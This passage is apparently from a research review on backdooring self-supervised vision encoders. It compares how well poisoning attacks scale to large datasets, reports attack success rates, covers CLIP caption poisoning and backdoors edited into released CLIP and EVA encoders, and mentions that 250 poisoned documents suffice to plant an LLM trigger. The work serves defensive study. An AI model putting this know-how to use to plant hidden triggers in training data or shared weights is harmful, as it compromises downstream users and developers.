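More repeats of the standard experiment would give better estimates for a ResNet-18 but wouldn't show what happens to an encoder trained on millions of images. The table lists the largest test of each attack that only alters or adds training images. ImageNet-1k is the full ImageNet training set, with 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million images. SSL-Backdoor has two rows because its largest dataset and its largest encoder come from separate experiments.

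| Attack | Pretraining data | Encoder | Attack success rate (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | ImageNet-1k | ResNet-18 | 2.0% |
| SSL-Backdoor | ImageNet-100 | ViT-B | 34.5% to 51.2% |
| CTRL | ImageNet-100 | ResNet-34 | 35.6% to 46.6% |
| PoisonedEncoder with a trigger | ImageNet-100 | ResNet-18 | 76.7% |
| CorruptEncoder | ImageNet subsets, sizes not stated in the text | ResNet-18 | described as high, values only plotted |
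| BLTO | ImageNet-100 | ResNet-34, ViT-S | 96.5% to 99.8%, 82.7% |
| Noisy Alignment | ImageNet-100 | ResNet-18 | 64.8% to 97.1% |

Wang and colleagues also tested their no-label attacks on nothing larger than ImageNet-100. The only stated success rate for a much larger image collection is therefore the 2.0% for SSL-Backdoor, the lowest in the table.

### One target class on ImageNet-1k

Saha and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 with MoCo v2 on ImageNet-1k after adding the trigger to every Rottweiler image, a poison rate of 0.1%. They then fitted a linear probe on 1% of the labels. When the 49,950 test images from other classes contained the trigger, the poisoned encoder classified 1,013 of them as Rottweilers, compared with 52 for a clean encoder.

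The closest ImageNet-100 experiment also poisoned the whole target class. It averaged 1,683 false positives among 4,950 images, an ASR of 34.0%. Both experiments used about 1,300 poisoned images, so the main planned change was to use ten times as many clean ones. The ASR fell by a factor of 17. This looks like evidence that an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the data, not just a certain number of images, but several other things changed too.

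The number of classes probably matters most, since ImageNet-1k has more than a hundred dog breeds that a triggered image could be mistaken for. Saha and colleagues list the five classes with the most false positives as Doberman, Staffordshire bullterrier, schipperke, EntleBucher and Rottweiler, but they don't say whether the list is in order. If it runs from most to fewest, the other four breeds each had at least as many false positives as Rottweiler's 1,013, and the five together had at least 5,065, about 10% of the test set. If Rottweiler had the most, the total was at most 5,065.

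The accuracy figures also suggest that much of the poison's effect on ImageNet-1k was to move images into classes other than Rottweiler. Accuracy on triggered images was 25.1% with the clean encoder and 19.5% with the poisoned one, a difference of 2,800 errors. False positives for Rottweiler rose by only 961, so they can account for at most about a third of the extra errors. On ImageNet-100, the poison caused about 760 extra errors but 1,660 extra false positives, so many of the new false positives were images that the classifier would have got wrong anyway.

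The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. With 1,000 classes, ordinary mistakes put about 0.1% of images in any one class, compared with about 0.5% with 100 classes. The poisoned encoder had 19 times as many false positives as the clean one on ImageNet-1k and about 74 times as many on ImageNet-100. By this ratio, the attack was four times weaker on ImageNet-1k, rather than 17 times weaker.

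The ImageNet-1k result also comes from one class, one trigger and one pretraining run, while the 34.0% is an average over an unstated number of target classes. Rottweilers were a typical target in the original MoCo v2 experiments, but the results of these attacks vary a lot from run to run. The ImageNet-1k encoder was also weak, with a clean accuracy of 30%, and its probe had only about 13 labeled images for distinguishing a Rottweiler from a Doberman.

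A stronger training recipe might change this result. Chen and colleagues ran SSL-Backdoor on ImageNet-100 with MoCo v2, but trained for 300 epochs instead of 200 and normalized the features before fitting the probe. Their ASR was 50.9%, more than five times the original 9.3%. If the recipe can change the ASR that much on ImageNet-100, the 2.0% is a poor guide to what the attack would achieve on ImageNet-1k with better training.

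Researchers could remove the largest of these problems with little compute by taking the encoder pretrained on ImageNet-1k and fitting a probe on only the 100 classes of ImageNet-100. Both experiments would then have the same number of classes, so any remaining gap would have to come from pretraining or chance. If the ASR rose from 2% to about 30%, the original drop would mostly reflect how ImageNet divides dogs into classes. Repeating the pretraining with other targets would require more compute, but at the speed reported for ImageNet-100, a 200-epoch run on ImageNet-1k would take about 240 GPU-hours on the same consumer cards.

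### Poison spread over ten kinds of cat

Saha and colleagues also tried to exploit the similarity between classes. They chose ten ImageNet-1k cat classes, from tabby and Siamese to tiger and snow leopard, and poisoned a tenth of the images in each, which again gave an overall poison rate of 0.1%.

Triggered images then produced 1,538 false positives for Egyptian cat, 608 for tabby and 561 for tiger cat. These were the three highest counts of any class, and five of the top ten classes were cats. With 1,000 classes, this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The trigger had evidently become linked to something that several cat classes share.

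Egyptian cats alone had an ASR of about 3.1%, higher than the Rottweilers' 2.0%, although the researchers had poisoned only about 130 Egyptian cat images. The effects of poisoning related classes may therefore add up. However, there are no clean-encoder counts for these classes, and the domestic cats are easy to confuse even without a trigger.

This attack is weak for an attacker who wants a particular label. The three leading cat labels together received about 5% of test images. But it could do more harm to a system that only has to detect cats than the ASR for any single breed suggests. The useful measure would be the share of non-cat images that receive any cat label, minus the same share for a clean encoder.

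### CorruptEncoder on growing subsets of ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues come closest to a systematic test of dataset size. They claim that CorruptEncoder is agnostic to dataset size, based on its high success rates with ImageNet subsets of different sizes.

How much these results support the claim depends on whether they fixed the number of poisoned images or the poison rate, and the text gives neither the subset sizes nor the number of poisoned images in each. The subsets exclude the 100 classes used for evaluation, so none can have more than 900 classes, or about 1.15 million images. In a set that large, their usual 650 poisoned images would be a rate of 0.06%, while their usual rate of 0.5% would require about 5,800. A steady ASR with 650 images would be strong evidence that a fixed number is enough. If they fixed the rate instead, the attacker would need more poisoned images as the dataset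 grew, and a steady ASR would not show whether a fixed number is enough.

Later results suggest that the final checkpoint may not be enough to judge this attack. Chen and colleagues reran an improved version, CorruptEncoder+, on ImageNet-100 with its inventors' reference images. With MoCo v2 and BYOL, the ASR reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs and then often fell. The final rates were 55.1% for MoCo v2 and 20.4% for BYOL. The attack therefore does work when another group runs it, which its failure on CIFAR-10 had left in doubt, but its ASR was well below the original 96.2%. An epoch on a million images contains about eight times as many weight updates as one on ImageNet-100, so a backdoor that weakens late in training could behave differently on the larger dataset even with the same number of epochs.

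*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) shows how to separate the number of poisoned examples from their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and trained each configuration with three random seeds. At every size, 250 documents were enough, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. That number can't be applied to image encoders, because the documents directly demonstrate the behaviour the attacker wants, while an image attack has to work through feature similarity.

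Researchers could test larger datasets by planting the same 650 Noisy Alignment composites in collections of 100, 300 and 1,000 ImageNet classes and scoring every encoder on the same 100 classes. Training the poisoned encoders with MoCo v2 for 200 epochs on three seeds would take about 1,000 GPU-hours, roughly as many as the first SSL-Backdoor experiments. Each poisoned image would still pass through the encoder 200 times at every dataset size, so a second version should reduce the number of epochs as the dataset grows.

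### The newer attacks on ImageNet-100

Chen and colleagues reran BLTO on ImageNet-100, which helps separate the effect of the poison from that of the trigger alone. With ResNet-18 encoders, they measured success rates of 31.6% to 77.6%, well below the original results with a ResNet-34. Adjusted for the same trigger's success on a clean encoder, the rates were 23.1% to 47.1%. If the adjustment is a subtraction, as their CIFAR-10 figures imply, the trigger succeeded on clean encoders at rates of 8.5% to 30.5%. BLTO's poison therefore has an effect on ImageNet-100, but it is much smaller than the headline rates.

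Sun and colleagues tested whether BLTO survives a large amount of unrelated clean data. They poisoned CIFAR-10 images and mixed them into a training set that also contained CIFAR-100 images, always keeping the poison at 1% of the total. The ASR was 91.3% when all the images came from CIFAR-10 and 99.4% when only 1% did, in which case every CIFAR-10 image in the training set must have been poisoned. The test would be a good model of a web collection in which most pictures are unrelated to the attacker's target, but BLTO's CIFAR-10 triggers also work on clean encoders, which left little room to detect any weakening. Noisy Alignment would be a better attack for the same experiment.

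CTRL has a more specific problem with the training recipes used on larger images. Gaussian blur, a common augmentation in contrastive training, removes the kind of faint, fine pattern that CTRL uses as a trigger. On ImageNet-100, Sun and colleagues found that adding blur to SimSiam's augmentations cut CTRL's ASR from 35.6% to 1.0%. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that removing blur raised the ASR from 22.0% to 81.1% with SimCLR and from 11.2% to 40.1% with MoCo v2.

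Two groups with different encoders and datasets reached the same result, and the effect is far larger than the usual variation between runs. The effect could also explain why CTRL failed with MoCo v2 in the rerun by Dai and colleagues, since blur is part of MoCo v2's standard recipe. A stronger trigger might survive blurring, which would fit the partial success of Zhang and colleagues with MoCo v2. Still, a developer can infer little about an encoder trained with blur from the high CIFAR-10 rates for CTRL at its default strength.

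The main image-only results for Noisy Alignment also stop at ImageNet-100. Chen and colleagues plot success rates for several architectures and report that the attack generalizes across them, but they don't vary the dataset size. Testing this attack on larger datasets would fill the most useful gap, because it has held up best in reruns.

### Training on images with captions

Researchers poisoned a larger dataset as early as 2021, but it contained text as well as images. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, presented in 2022, Carlini and Terzis attacked CLIP, a method that trains an image encoder and a text encoder to give an image and its caption similar features. They used Conceptual Captions, which has about three million captioned images from the web. Poisoning 300 pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, was enough to create a backdoor, and poisoning two or three could make the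 model misclassify one image chosen in advance.

These numbers are far below any in the image-only experiments because the attacker controls the captions as well as the images. The attacker can put the trigger on any picture and caption it "a photo of a dog". Training then matches the trigger to the word "dog" directly, without relying on two random crops to separate the trigger from the object. A false caption works much like a false label in supervised learning. The result shows that poisoning a small share of a dataset with millions of entries can matter, but it isn't evidence that poisoned unlabeled images would have the same effect.

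Even with captions, the attack's success depends on the clean data. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on 500,000 pairs from the same collection, with 500 poisoned pairs, and evaluated the image encoder with a linear probe. They also tested their own version of the attack, in which half of the poisoned pairs combine a picture of the target object with a matching caption.

| Target class | ASR, clean encoder | ASR, attack of Carlini and Terzis | ASR, CorruptEncoder with captions |
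|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 1.0% | 94% | 97.7% |
| Ski mask | 1.4% | 96% | 96.6% |
| Rottweiler | 1.7% | 0% | 57% |
| Komondor | 0.3% | 0% | 60.9% |
| Lorikeet | 1.9% | 0.1% | 89% |

The researchers attribute the three failures to having too few clean pairs about those animals. The probe learns from images, so the attack needs two links, one from the trigger to the word and one from the word to real pictures of the class. The attacker supplies the first, but the second has to come from ordinary captions unless the attacker adds it too. The improvement with the second version supports this explanation.

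A larger collection could therefore help this attack by including more captioned Rottweilers, contrary to the simple expectation that more clean data dilutes the poison. The balance may also depend on the evaluation, because a classifier that compares images directly with class names, a common way to use CLIP, needs only the first link.

Chen and colleagues later adapted Noisy Alignment to CLIP using 50,000 randomly chosen pairs from the same source. They describe their 250 poisoned images as 0.05% of the training data, but 250 of 50,000 is 0.5%. A CLIP model they trained from scratch had an ASR of 93.1% but classified only 16.2% of ordinary images correctly.

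Their tests on finished models are more relevant to the encoders people download. They took versions of CLIP and SigLIP, a similar method, that others had trained on web data, and continued training them on the poisoned pairs. The ASR was 100% for CLIP and 99.0% for SigLIP, so extensive clean pretraining doesn't prevent a ViT-B image encoder, the size used in both models, from learning a backdoor afterwards. But the poison came in a short final stage on a small dataset, where it was much more concentrated than it would have been among the hundreds of millions of pairs in CLIP's original training.

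### Backdoors edited into finished encoders

The largest encoders with published backdoors didn't get them from poisoned pretraining data. In BadEncoder, a 2022 attack, the attacker takes a trained encoder and changes its weights so that it gives images containing the trigger the features of a chosen target. The attacker then has to persuade people to download the altered copy.

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, applied this approach to two encoders that vision-language models use, CLIP's ViT-L (about 300 million parameters) and EVA's ViT-G (about a billion). Their attack, BadVision, first finds a nearly invisible trigger that already moves features towards those of a target image. It then adjusts the weights, using only 5,000 images, to strengthen that effect while preserving the features of ordinary images.

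They connected each encoder to a language model, had it caption triggered images from five datasets, and counted how often the captions mentioned the target, such as a cat on a carpet. For comparison, they optimized a faint pattern against the unaltered encoders.

| Encoder | ASR, optimized pattern without a backdoor | ASR, BadEncoder | ASR, BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L | 10% to 53% | 0% to 4% | 100% |
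| EVA ViT-G | 0% to 3% | 99% to 100% | 98% to 99% |

BadVision's success clearly comes mostly from the altered weights, although on CLIP the pattern alone could do up to half as well. Without further adjustment, the backdoor also affected a second language model almost twice the size of the first. The altered features led to false descriptions of a whole scene, which fills part of a gap left by linear probes.

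Large encoders can therefore hold a strong backdoor. EVA's result is especially informative because Liu and Zhang chose it to represent masked autoencoders, the kind of encoder on which SSL-Backdoor nearly failed. SSL-Backdoor probably did poorly there more because of what the encoder learns from poisoned images than because its features can't hold a backdoor.

But editing an encoder is much easier than poisoning its training data. An attacker who edits the encoder can directly optimize the link between trigger and target, check the result and try again. Someone who posts pictures online has to hope that another organization's training run forms the link. Liu and Zhang also tried two attacks that poison image-text data on smaller CLIP encoders. These raised the average similarity between triggered images and the target image by at most 0.033, whereas BadVision raised it from 0.29 to 0.85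 on the larger CLIP encoder. The comparison shows that we can't infer from successful editing that poisoning would also succeed. It doesn't show that the poisoning attacks failed at their own goal, because they aim for a class rather than the detailed features of one picture.

BadEncoder's results also show that predictions from small experiments can be wrong for larger encoders. Chen and colleagues measured an ASR of 94% to 98% on ImageNet-100 with four training methods. On CLIP's ViT-L, the attack almost never succeeded and badly damaged the encoder's ordinary features, yet it worked nearly every time on the even larger EVA. These results don't show a trend with model size, because the attack's goal was harder in the vision-language tests, and CLIP and EVA differ in training as well as size.

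### Encoders of the DINO family

None of the papers in the table of largest tests pretrained a DINOv2- or DINOv3-class model on poisoned images. The largest dataset for which they report a success rate, ImageNet-1k, is about 1,300 times smaller than DINOv3's training set. The ImageNet-1k test also omitted the automatic selection that DINOv3's developers used, which kept about one image in ten. If the selection treated poisoned images like any others, an attacker would have to post about ten for every one that reached the encoder. It might instead favour or reject composites and images with odd patches. Researchers could check this by running poisoned images through a similar filter, without training an encoder.

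Some defences already assume that these large encoders are clean. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen et al.) compares a suspect encoder's features with those of trusted public encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP, and treats a mismatch on an image as a sign of a backdoor. This is reasonable when an attacker has tampered with only one encoder, but if several developers collected the same poisoned images from the web, the trusted encoders could share the backdoor and produce matching features. An attacker would probably struggle to affect every reference encoder in the same way, though, because the same poisoned images often have very different effects under different training methods. Researchers could test this on ImageNet-100 by training the suspect and reference encoders on the same poisoned dataset and measuring how often the defence still detects the trigger.
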